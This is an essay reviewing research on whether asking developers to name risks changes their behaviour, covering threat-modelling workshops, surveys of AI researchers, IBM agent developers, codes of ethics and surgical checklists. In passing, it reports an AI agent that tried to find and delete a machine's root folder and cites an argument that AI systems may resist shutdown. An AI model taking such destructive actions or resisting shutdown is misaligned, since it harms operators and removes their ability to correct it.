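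In later work, the researchers used developer workshops to win support from product managers, who decide what developers spend their time on. *Incorporating Software Security* (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2022) argues that many competent teams neglect security because product managers don't give it priority or resources. A developer who leaves a workshop with a good list but no time to work on it has the same problem as the busy staff in New York.

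### Biologists who examine misuse of their own projects

While threat modellers usually imagine an attack on something they want to protect, synthetic biologists, who redesign living things for useful purposes, may have to imagine someone using their own work as a weapon, which is less pleasant to think about. In the mid-2000s, Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando led seminars on this subject for life scientists in Britain and later in other countries. They found that few participants had given it much thought and many knew little about the international treaty banning biological weapons. Such a seminar can reveal a gap in safety thinking, but not whether anyone later changed an experiment.

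Students in iGEM, an annual synthetic biology competition, face more demanding questions about risk. Teams describe the risks of their projects, including possible misuse, on forms that safety specialists review, and some work needs permission before it starts. As with Stanford's grant applicants, the students answer to someone who can stop their work, so it is hard to tell how much effect the questions have by themselves.

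Sharing an office doesn't guarantee influence either. The anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett joined an American synthetic biology centre in 2006 to work with its biologists on ethical and security questions. They later published an account of how the centre came to reject their approach.

A detailed answer in a misuse exercise might also help somebody cause the harm, which is a problem the CV-screening team doesn't face. A sensible team will keep its written answers general and discuss the details with a few trusted people. That makes the exercise safer but leaves outsiders with little to evaluate.

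### Conversations about advanced AI

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Nearly all had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another large AI conference. In each 40-to-60-minute interview, Gates presented two arguments and asked for the researcher's opinion. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. These arguments concern AI as a whole, so the interviews weren't strictly risk elicitation, and they included a good deal of persuasion.

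Of the 58 people Gates asked, 24 (41%) said they had changed their mind about something during the interview. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new at work.

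These numbers are surprisingly high for an hour's conversation. But the follow-up asked only whether beliefs had changed, not in which direction, so a researcher who had become less worried could also answer yes. The "new action" might have been a safety project or just reading a paper. There was no comparison group, and the researchers were replying to the person who had interviewed them. They may also have been unusually agreeable, since Gates reports that the low acceptance rate for the initial invitation biased the sample towards friendly people. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, though, so it probably didn't attract mainly people who were already worried.

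The gap between 51% and 15% is informative despite these weaknesses. During the interviews, 13 of the 55 people who discussed working on AI alignment were potentially interested. Nearly all of those 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or an incentive. Others said that it wasn't their problem, or that they had the wrong skills. None of those who later reported a new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. What people say at the end of an interview seems to be a poor guide to what they will do afterward.

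### Volunteers, and investigators who assess themselves

The five programmes that published an evaluation have similar weaknesses.

| Programme | Who assessed it | Last check | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipse and colleagues, DSM | The interviewer and his co-authors | End of the 12-week programme | The same people's earlier answers |
| Lange and colleagues, Google | Facilitators and their co-authors | No fixed time | None |
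| Stevens and colleagues, New York | The researchers who taught the method, partly from the agency's logs | 120 days | Earlier practice and answers |
| Weir and colleagues, three organisations | The researchers who ran the workshops | 12 months | The same teams' earlier interviews |
| Gates, AI researchers | Participants, in reply to the interviewer | 5 to 6 months | None |

Studying only volunteers can make an intervention look more useful to an organisation than it is. In New York, 20 of the 25 participants (80%) adopted threat modelling. If none of the 42 other employees would have adopted it, the rate for the whole agency would have been 30%. The true figure is probably in between, since some people stay away from a study because they are busy rather than because they object. Requiring everyone to attend wouldn't necessarily help. Lange and colleagues keep their workshops voluntary partly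 because engineers resent having ethics imposed on them, and even some volunteers asked whether the facilitators were going to block their work.

A waiting list would deal with much of this. Google could invite teams to sign up as usual, randomly choose half for a workshop now, and offer it to the others six months later. Both halves would be volunteers, so the comparison would be fair.

It is harder to avoid having investigators assess their own work, because the people who know a project well enough to judge it are often those who ran the exercise, and outsiders may not be given access. Stevens and colleagues would have liked more independent judges for the defence plans, but confidentiality made that impractical. They reduced the problem by using evidence that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the training, such as whether an account had a second login step. A company that can't let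 outsiders read its design documents could decide in advance which tests, approvals or product settings to count, and assign the counting to an employee who doesn't know which teams attended.

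## Interviews and surveys on what becomes of a named risk

Most developers have no social scientist following up on the risks they name, and whether they act on those risks depends largely on their deadlines, managers and colleagues. Interviews and surveys are useful because developers can explain why they dropped a concern, while someone reading a published statement or a finished program can only guess. But these explanations are self-reports, and people who did nothing about a risk may prefer explanations that make them look better.

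Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities for *That's important, but...* (2023). All 20 did research that could lead to systems for the public, and all thought it was important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so unless something like a grant application required it. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies. They identified four factors that influence whether such researchers deal with possible harms: their relationship with product teams, a company culture that favours innovation and speed, misconceptions about societal impact, and a lack of organised support.

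*The Perils of Agency* reports interviews with 35 IBM developers of AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision. Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles, such as privacy or fairness, that most concerned them about their product, and rated how relevant related risks were. The interviewer studied awareness by asking how the developer's team had recently discussed those risks, and motivation by having the developer rank five relevant risks and explain the order. To study ability, the interviewer had the developer diagram one risk the team had tried to reduce, with causes on one side, consequences on the other, and the team's safeguards against each.

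In these accounts, developers fail to see a risk, think it is someone else's job, gain nothing by acting on it, have no good way to reduce it, or are afraid to mention it.

### Not seeing the risk

Researchers don't seem to learn to look ahead from experience alone. Eighteen of the 20 academics had already seen their research have unintended consequences. One had put a demonstration of a language system online, expecting few visitors, and the public sent it more than a million inputs that exposed its faults. The researcher spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter. Yet ten of the 20 said they didn't spend enough time thinking about consequences, and four said they spent none.

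Many assumed that research with good aims would do little harm. One professor, whose work is meant to reduce an existing problem, said it "doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". Others thought their work was too obscure or preliminary for anyone to misuse, but none could say at what stage it would need a closer look. Some relied on their university's research ethics board, which doesn't review such consequences.

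Researchers in industry made a similar mistake. All but two of the 25 confused harm to society with research integrity or the welfare of study participants. One of those who did, asked for an example of the team assessing societal harm, described protecting participants' privacy. When the interviewer clarified the question, the researcher realised that the team had been mixing up the two in its own meetings. So people can give a long, sincere answer to a question about societal harm while discussing a different subject.

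The IBM developers mostly noticed risks that would stop their product from working or keep clients from using it. Nineteen talked about inaccurate models, whose errors can build up over a long task, and 16 about actions that nobody could explain or trace. Ten worried about damage to the systems that agents connect to. One agent had alarmed the company's security team by trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a machine. Developers paid less attention to job losses and users' privacy, although 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal data, which they presumably saw mainly as security failures.

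The researchers caution that developers may know about harms they didn't emphasise. All 35 developers worked for one company and had experience dealing with risks in their products, so colleagues without that experience may notice even less. The three people who sorted the answers into themes were IBM employees, although they discussed the themes with outside researchers.

A much larger British survey suggests that AI researchers often worry about misuse without having a particular misuse in mind. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published AI papers, and they reported the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam, who did most of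 the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of these answers described a specific use. One respondent wrote only that AI is powerful and "can be misused in the wrong hands". Fraud came up in 0.9% of all answers.

This is weak evidence that the researchers couldn't have been more specific. The question was about AI in general and didn't ask for details, so "misuse" may have been shorthand for something they could have described. Only 4,260 of the 99,516 people the team emailed gave usable responses, or about 4%. (The published response rate of 7.6% seems to count everyone who started the survey.)

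The survey also gives little evidence that AI researchers are less aware of risks than other people. From a list of possible harms, they most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime, as the British public had in 2023. Although they chose the same harms, the two groups differed more on how these compared with the benefits. About 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% of the public.

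Knowledge may matter more for less familiar risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about AI safety might have made people more worried, or people who were already worried might have read more about it.

### Thinking it is someone else's job

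In universities, students and professors can each assume that the other has thought about harm. Several junior academics relied on their advisers to spot bad consequences, while some professors believed ethics courses had prepared their students to do so. Other academics thought they weren't responsible for what people did with their research. One had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

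Many industry researchers started thinking about harm once they knew a product team would use their work, but by then they were losing control of it. One didn't know whether the company would use their research, because of non-disclosure agreements between teams. Another, whose work was going into a recommendation system, wanted to sit in on early meetings to point out possible harms, but thought it unfair to expect researchers to reduce harms when "the product people are the ones who misuse our research".

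Product teams may not hear the researchers' warnings either. One group of researchers wrote a paper on the limitations of their models for describing images to blind people. They named the risks there, but the product team was unlikely to read the paper. By the time the researchers published it, the team had already built the models into new features to meet a quarterly goal.

Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers described risks they felt belonged to another team or fell outside their role. One said, "I'm the tech guy", and regarded regulation as the organisation's concern. Another team's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's owners didn't consider a priority, so the team had to work around it. One developer thought an office worker using the agent should take the blame when it performs badly, but another didn't want anyone to lose their job over an agent's mistake.

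At the CV-screening company, the engineer who trained the model could leave the issue of career gaps to the product manager, who could leave it to the client. The client could leave it to recruiters, who had bought the tool to avoid reading every CV.

People may also find it easier to see misuse as a problem with AI in general than with their own model. Malicious use was the most common worry in the British survey, which asked about AI in general, at 10.6% of answers. It made up only 4% of the risks that developers mentioned in Hugging Face model cards, which describe their own models. The groups and tasks are quite different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

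### Gaining nothing by acting

The academics blamed pressure to publish quickly. Stopping to think about consequences delays a paper, and one professor said "there are no consequences in academia" for not doing so. Two others discovered problems only after publication and wanted to warn readers, but found they would have to either retract the paper or add a lot of new research to publish a revised version.

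In companies, the pressure comes more from launch dates. One research team had built a computer vision algorithm that treated gender as binary and wanted to address this before releasing it, but a product manager pushed them to move quickly. In another company, developers added facial recognition to internal tools and ignored the research group's guidelines. They reported to a manager outside research and were trying to produce a prototype as fast as possible.

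The IBM study gives the clearest picture of these incentives. The table shows how many of the 35 developers raised each consideration.

| Reason to give a risk priority | Developers | Reason to put off reducing risks | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's work | 14 | Engineering cost | 22 |
| Users' willingness to adopt it | 13 | Worse performance | 12 |
| Serious failures in live use | 12 | Competing business priorities | 10 |
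| Legal or regulatory penalties | 11 | Time pressure | 9 |
| Client or business goals | 9 | Cost of extra computation | 6 |

These are counts of what came up in conversation, so a developer who didn't mention time pressure may still have felt it. But nearly all the reasons to act concern the product's success. A client will complain if the screening tool gives the same CV a different score each time, but may never notice if it consistently ranks parents too low. The law can give the company a reason to prevent harm to outsiders by making that harm expensive, and some developers did mention the EU's AI Act.

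Attention from senior people may also help. One expert told Deng and colleagues that researchers at their organisation wrote far better impact assessments after learning that their manager and some top executives would read them. This is one person's impression of their own programme, but one engineer's team at Stanford responded similarly when it expected a panel's review.

### Having no good way to fix it

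Developers may find that the available ways to reduce a risk make the product worse. Fifteen of the IBM developers made their agents more predictable with fixed steps, actions or output formats. Eight restricted the tools an agent could use, seven required a person to approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier tasks. All of these measures reduce the flexibility that makes an agent worth building. One developer said the product becomes less valuable "the more you limit these tools."

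Other safeguards have the same faults as the agent. Fourteen developers added checks on the agent's work, sometimes by having a second language model review it. But 17 developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, and one pointed out that a second model is "another point of failure". Ten had trouble measuring risks. A developer of a legal agent said there was almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct. Another developer used a disclaimer as a safeguard and called it "a crappy solution".

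Still, a lack of means can be hard to distinguish from a lack of motivation. A team that can't make an agent safe could remove the dangerous feature or decide not to launch the agent. When developers say that no good remedy exists, they may mean that every remedy would require the company to give up more than it is willing to.

Designers of apps and websites also ask for better tools. *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm* (Namer and Joines, 2025) surveyed 96 American designers in 2023, and 70 of them thought tools or checklists would help. Yet earlier researchers had collected 63 methods for ethical design, nearly half of them published in academic journals that practitioners often have to pay to read. None of the academics in Do and colleagues' study reported using existing tools, such as the Envisioning Cards. Developers may not know about these tools, may find them unsuitable, or may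 want a tool in principle but not use it in practice.

Deng and colleagues partly tested this. With help from the 25 researchers and 16 experts on impact assessment or responsible computing, they designed an impact assessment for research projects. It includes examples of stakeholders and harms, questions about accidental and malicious misuse, and a final step of planning how to reduce the most serious risks. Fifteen research interns at a large technology company then had a week to complete it for a current project. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and 11 returned to it at least once.

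Twelve of the 15 interns agreed that the form had convinced them, or further convinced them, to consider the harms of their research. One had assumed that technology to assist blind people couldn't have bad effects, then thought of some and planned to change the design. On five-point scales, the interns gave the form an average of 4.07 for identifying negative impacts and 3.67 for helping them prepare remedies. All 15 would recommend the form to others, but eight didn't agree that they would use it again.

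That last result is a good reason to distrust recommendations as a measure of success. The trial also had no comparison group, and interns are easier to interest in a new form than busy senior staff are. Seven participants disagreed that the form had helped them overcome practical obstacles to considering harm, apparently because they hadn't noticed any.

### Not daring to speak

Some researchers saw a risk, thought it mattered, and said nothing. One junior researcher in Deng and colleagues' study was working on an algorithm that swaps faces in images, and realised that people under 18 might misuse it. But the manager was enthusiastic about the project, and the researcher didn't want to be "a buzz killer". Another newcomer mostly told colleagues how the research could help them, and avoided talking about the harm it might do. A third researcher's company had laid off people working on AI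 ethics, which discouraged the remaining staff from raising possible harms with their managers.

The researcher might have left the face-swapping concern off a list of risks that the manager would read, for fear of the manager's reaction. Anonymous answers would probably work better, but on a team of four, everyone may guess who wrote what. One of the designers said they had to weigh "the personal cost of speaking up" whenever they noticed a problem, and thought this burden fell disproportionately on women and underrepresented groups.

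*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, partly supports this. It asked 217 software practitioners about ethical problems at their employer, including whether they could intervene and felt comfortable sharing what they had noticed. Women, disabled people, and Black, Indigenous and other people of colour reported ethical concerns more often. But these groups also felt more able to address the problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are the most intimidated. Practitioners in general often lacked the support they needed.

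The comparisons between groups are uncertain. The two largest groups in the sample were white men in richer countries (62 people) and Black women in poorer ones (61 people), so a difference that seems to be about race or gender could reflect different countries, employers or kinds of software.

We can't tell from these studies how common silence is. People who are afraid to criticise their employer may also avoid talking to researchers about it. In Deng and colleagues' interviews and design sessions, participants refused to be recorded 11 times, perhaps out of fear or perhaps only to protect unpublished work. Half of the 96 designers said that their teams discussed ethics and harm only occasionally or never. Designers on teams that rarely or never discuss harm might have concerns they don't raise, or they might not have any concerns.

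### Imagination or power

Researchers disagree about which of these problems matters most. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) takes its title from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought forecasters fail through a lack of either nerve or imagination. The paper argues that failures of imagination have become more important for AI because research reaches the public quickly and people's pictures of the future are too simple. If so, developers mainly need tools like Farsight that help them think of more harms.

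David Gray Widder and colleagues defend a different view in *It's about power* (2023), a study of software engineers' ethical concerns. They found that many engineers had already noticed a problem but couldn't get it resolved, often because of their employer's incentives or their own insecure position. On this view, giving such engineers a longer list of risks would mostly make them feel worse.

A third position is that developers have more power than they use. *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) argues that tech workers are scarce and valuable, and notes that some have fought uses of technology they found repellent, even at the risk of their jobs. The argument is plausible for a senior engineer whom several companies want to hire, but less so for a junior researcher who has just watched colleagues get laid off.

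The best evidence for the imagination view comes from people whose managers hadn't stopped them from thinking of harms, but who changed their minds as soon as someone helped them think. A computational biologist told Deng and colleagues that the only possible harm was someone making bioweapons, which the government would surely notice. A virtual-reality researcher at a financial company saw no need for impact assessments because other staff handled security and legal problems. After working through the draft form, both identified ways that people could accidentally misuse their research and agreed that this was worth assessing.

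The face-swapping case, the ignored facial recognition guidelines and the algorithm that researchers didn't want to release all support the power view. In each case somebody had named the risk, and more imagination wouldn't have helped. The engineering costs that 22 IBM developers mentioned are also a matter of power, since somebody else usually decides how much time a team can spend on safeguards.

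The designers' answers fall in between. When asked about the biggest barriers to considering harm, 65 designers chose conflicting goals, 61 a lack of time or resources, 57 a lack of knowledge or training, 52 resistance from stakeholders, and 42 company or team culture. They could choose any number of barriers, and 81 chose at least two. Most of the options concern power, but designers chose a lack of knowledge almost as often as the leading answers.

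Interviews and surveys probably exaggerate the importance of power, because developers can describe warnings that a manager ignored but not harms that never occurred to them. Blaming a deadline is also more comfortable than admitting indifference. However, people who design tools for naming harms have a reason to emphasise a lack of imagination, because their tools can solve that problem.

The two problems also make each other worse. One industry researcher thought it wasn't feasible to assess harms without knowing whether a product team would use the work, and people who can't influence a decision have little reason to imagine its consequences. Giving them a say might lead them to think of more consequences. Imagining consequences in detail can also give people a bit more influence. An engineer at the screening company who can explain how a mother with a four-year career gap loses an interview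 has a better chance of getting a week for testing than one who warns about "bias". But the engineer still needs a manager willing to delay the launch.

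## How asking compares with other ways to change safety culture

Instead of asking developers to name risks, a company that wants them to care more about harm could publish a code of ethics, tell programmers that preventing harm is part of their job, send them on a course, or give them a checklist. Researchers have tested all of these, though often on students, surgeons or building workers. Hospital studies are especially informative because hospitals record who gets hurt, so researchers can study the last of the five levels of effect. Studies of developers hardly ever reach that level.

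### Codes of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, adopted a code of ethics for its members in 1972 and revised it in 2018. It says the code is meant as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

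Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to read a short version of the code, with a link to the full text, and told this group it was the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 scenarios about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Most were based on questions programmers had posted online. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

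The code of ethics made no significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write software that cheats a test, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

The control group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment shows only that the code added nothing detectable to a one-line reminder. A company that never mentions ethics might gain more from adopting a code. The groups were also small, with about 50 professionals in each, so the researchers would often have missed a difference of less than 27 percentage points in the share of people who chose a given answer. Earlier research, mostly outside computing, is more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which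 people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

The ACM's code tells members to analyse the possible risks of their systems, which is a kind of risk elicitation. But the experiment couldn't show whether the code helps people notice a risk, because the scenarios described each dilemma for them. Of the 105 professionals, 100 already thought ethical behaviour is important for success in an organisation. A developer at the CV-screening company could agree with every line of the code and still not realise that the model treats a career gap as a lack of experience.

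McNamara and colleagues' accidental finding about the Volkswagen scandal may be more useful. After the scenarios, they asked whether students had recognised any news stories, and 19 mentioned the scandal. None of the 19 had agreed to write the cheating software, a significant difference from the other students. The researchers suggest helping developers see parallels between their own decisions and notorious cases, much as Farsight does by showing news reports beside a prompt. However, the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal. Those who follow such news may care more about ethics anyway, and they also knew how badly the scandal had ended for Volkswagen.

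### Telling programmers that it is their job

Some developers see a risk but think someone else should deal with it. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger‑Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, tested whether a short message can change this. They recruited 263 programmers in the United States for a five-minute online survey and randomly assigned each to read one of two texts about AI bias.

Both texts cited "leading experts" as authorities. In one, the experts agreed that a programmer's role is technical, that fairness is a matter for specialised teams and managers, and that autonomous systems will eventually be responsible for their own decisions. In the other, they agreed that the role is also ethical and that programmers share responsibility for preventing bias. Participants then rated statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups" from 1 to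 7.

Programmers who had read that they were responsible averaged 5.36 on intention to correct bias, and the others averaged 4.72, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. Nearly all of the difference came from the half of the sample less committed to equality between social groups, where the averages were 5.02 and 3.71. Among the more egalitarian programmers they were 5.70 and 5.61, perhaps because they intended to correct bias whatever the experts thought. If so, a message about responsibility works best on the people least likely to volunteer for a workshop.

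Román Almánzar and colleagues conclude that a sense of responsibility boosts programmers' intentions, but their study had no neutral group. The responsibility message may have raised intentions, or the other message may have lowered them by giving people an excuse. The second possibility would matter just as much to companies, since many developers already hear that ethics belongs to the legal department.

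Demand effects are also a serious problem here, because participants had just read that programmers should combat bias and then answered questions that used much the same language. Even a sincere change in intention tends to produce a smaller change in behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and found that an average change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention produced a change of 0.36 in behaviour. At that rate, a message that changed intentions by 0.39 standard deviations would change behaviour by about 0.2.

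The message didn't significantly change how severe programmers thought the problem of AI bias was. Intention can therefore change without a clear change in risk perception, so a company might get developers to act on a risk without first making them more worried about it. But Román Almánzar and colleagues named the harm in both texts, and developers need more than a sense of responsibility to know where to look for other harms. A company could give developers the message first and then ask them to name risks.

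### Ethics teaching

A course lasts longer than a message and can give students practice at noticing problems. Many computing departments now include short ethics modules in their technical courses. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2023) reports that such modules at Northeastern University had a positive effect on students' moral attitudes, and that students felt better prepared for ethical problems at work. These results are self-reported by students who had just taken a class on the subject, and they don't show whether those students later write different software.

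A controlled experiment in philosophy classes measured behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) randomly assigned 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. They then examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. The share of meals containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat, and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity.

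So a single ethics class can modestly change what people do. But the class concerned one act, and students could order a different lunch without asking a manager or missing a deadline. A computing department could copy the experiment by teaching half its sections about unrepresentative data and the other half about something unrelated, then inspecting the projects students submit later in the year. That would test whether the teaching affects what students build for a grade.

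### Training people to spot hazards

Building crews often meet before a job to name the hazards they expect and decide how to avoid them, which is close to risk elicitation. A research team that included Alex Albert and Matthew Hallowell tested ways to improve these meetings, and the Construction Industry Institute's *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition* (2013) describes the results.

The team first measured how many hazards the crews were missing. Two safety managers and a researcher watched each crew during a four-hour work period and recorded every hazard it encountered. A crew's score was the share of these hazards it had named, so a crew that named 8 of 20 scored 40%. On average, crews named fewer than half. Scoring crews this way avoids the problems of simply counting the harms people name, such as padded lists. Trials with software developers have no such total, because nobody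 can record everyone a CV tool harms by watching it for a few hours.

All three methods the team tested used a list of energy types that can injure people, such as gravity, pressure and temperature. A worker who goes through the list is less likely to think only of falls. The first method added a scoring system for the meeting, which showed supervisors what a better meeting would look like. The second used a magnetic board where crews displayed hazards and added new ones as they worked. In the third, workers explored a virtual building site and learned immediately which hazards they had missed.

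The team tried each method on six crews, three at each of two sites. It staggered the start of training at each site over about two weeks, so that if each crew improved just when its own training began, a change in the weather or a visit from head office would be an unlikely explanation. The share of hazards that crews named rose by a weighted average of 31 percentage points with the meeting scores, 30 with the board and 27 with the virtual site. Results varied by site. With the meeting scores, crews on a modular construction project gained 26 to 38 points, while crews at a power plant gained 15 to 23.

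This is among the best evidence that a scaffold helps working people name risks. But the observers knew when the training had started, and two weeks is too short to show whether crews kept it up. The trials also didn't measure injuries. Robson and colleagues (2012) reviewed 22 randomised trials of health and safety training and found strong evidence that it changes workers' behaviour but insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries and illness. In addition, building workers look for hazards to themselves and their colleagues, not to strangers.

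### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Most items confirm a known precaution, such as giving the patient antibiotics within the past hour. But the checklist also includes a brief prompt to name risks. Before the first cut, the surgeon describes critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthetist raises any concerns about this particular patient.

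*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with serious complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

In one hospital, better timing of antibiotics seems to be the reason. The share of patients who received them at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. In another, staff took all six of the precautions that the researchers measured for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The conversations may have helped, or something other than the checklist may have. For example, staff may have been more careful because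 they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate this effect from the others, although complications fell whether or not a researcher was in the room.

Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist quickly, and Ontario's government made hospitals publish how often they used it. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted the checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the halving in the original study.

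Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since 61% had day surgery and a fifth had eye operations, but deaths didn't fall significantly among emergency patients or those who stayed in hospital either. A more likely explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports doubts about this from Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. They also note that Ontario didn't require team training, and that the other studies with large effects combined the checklist with team training or a much broader safety system. Still, 97 of the 101 hospitals had run some educational programme,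 so a lack of training can't be the whole explanation.

In an article published by Longwoods, supporters of the checklist, including two of Haynes's co-authors, strongly questioned the study's methods and feared that its publication would harm patients.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, a Norwegian trial by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, had a stronger design than either study. It introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one specialty at a time and in random order, with standardised lectures. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%, and deaths from 1.6% to 1.0%, although the fall in deaths could easily have been chance. The 11.5% covers only operations in which staff completed the whole checklist, and they may have been more likely to skip it when a case was going badly. When all operations after the introduction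 are included, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4, still a large effect. But the trial covered only five specialties, so an unrelated improvement in one or two could have affected the result.

The same research project also surveyed staff at one of the hospitals, and *Impact of the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist on safety culture* (2013) reports that the checklist had "rather limited impact on the safety culture". So patients may have benefited even though staff attitudes hardly changed. A company that cares mainly about its customers' safety could accept that result, as long as someone already knows which steps prevent the harm. The outcome also depends heavily on the hospital. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent improvement overall.

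### Broader programmes

Some hospitals combine training with visits from senior managers, systems for reporting mistakes, and regular meetings about what went wrong. Weaver and colleagues (2013) reviewed 33 studies of efforts to improve hospital safety culture. Twenty involved training in teamwork or communication, eight involved ward tours by managers or mixed groups of staff, and eight evaluated programmes with several parts. Twenty-nine of the 33 reported some improvement in safety culture or in what happened to patients. However, most compared the same hospital before and after the change, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. Hospitals whose programmes failed would also have been less likely to publish their results.

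*Impact of the Norwegian National Patient Safety Program* (Haugen, 2021) found that safety culture improved when Norwegian hospitals used the surgical checklist as part of a national campaign that also involved boards, managers and theatre staff. In the earlier survey, the checklist did little for safety culture. The later improvement only coincided with the campaign, though, and other changes in the hospitals may have contributed to it.

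Neily and colleagues (2010) had a better comparison. They studied 108 US veterans' hospitals, 74 of which had trained their surgical staff to work as teams and hold briefings before and after each operation. The trainers then kept in touch with those hospitals for a year. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the 34 still waiting for training. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned, so those that trained first may have been keener or had more room to improve.

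The workshops at Google and the security workshops for ordinary software teams resemble these programmes on a small scale, but no software company has published anything comparable to the veterans' study.

### The methods side by side

The table compares the methods using the same five levels. For hospitals, it uses a change in how staff treat patients instead of a design change.

| Method | What it asks of people | Highest level of effect shown | Size of effect | Time covered | Quality of evidence |
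|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Read a set of principles | None | No significant difference in 11 scenarios | Minutes | Randomised but small |
| Message about responsibility | Read a short text | Changed intention | 0.39 standard deviations | Minutes | Randomised, no neutral group |
| Ethics modules in computing | Discuss cases in class | Changed attitudes | Varies with the question | Length of the course | Mostly self-report |
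| Hazard training in construction | Look for each type of energy before and during work | More risks named | 27 to 31 percentage points | About two weeks | Staggered start, six crews per method |
| Surgical checklist | Confirm precautions aloud as a team | Less harm | Complications from 11.0% to 7.0% in eight hospitals, from 3.86% to 3.82% in Ontario | Under a year | Large studies that disagree, one small randomised trial |
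| Broader hospital programmes | Train together, hold briefings, review mistakes | Less harm | Deaths down 18%, against 7% without training | A year or more | Mostly before-and-after studies |
| Asking developers to name harms | List how their own product could hurt people | More risks named in a controlled trial, less harm in one field study | 2.4 to 3.0 more harms named unaided, five account takeovers stopped | Minutes in the trial, 120 days in the field | Small trial, field study with no comparison group |

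This table can't reliably rank the methods because the studies measured different outcomes, and adding three harms to a list is much easier than preventing one. Almost no study has compared these methods directly. The Farsight trial compared two forms of asking, an AI tool and a written guide, and the code-of-ethics experiment compared a code with a one-line reminder. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned software teams to a harm exercise, a course or a checklist and then examined their products.

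The hospital results are the most impressive, but they may not carry over to software. Surgeons know in advance that a late antibiotic can lead to infection, and they find out within weeks whether a patient is infected. They are also in the same room as the patient they might harm. The CV-screening team has none of these advantages. Its product also changes every few months, so a checklist written for the last version might miss a new problem.

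Some software risks are more like surgical ones. Developers know that they should hash passwords and check that their test data doesn't overlap with their training data, and a colleague can confirm either in a few minutes. For these risks, a checklist is probably better than an open question because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering them. If developers identify a new harm when answering an open question, they can add a precaution against it to the checklist so the next team doesn't have to rediscover it.

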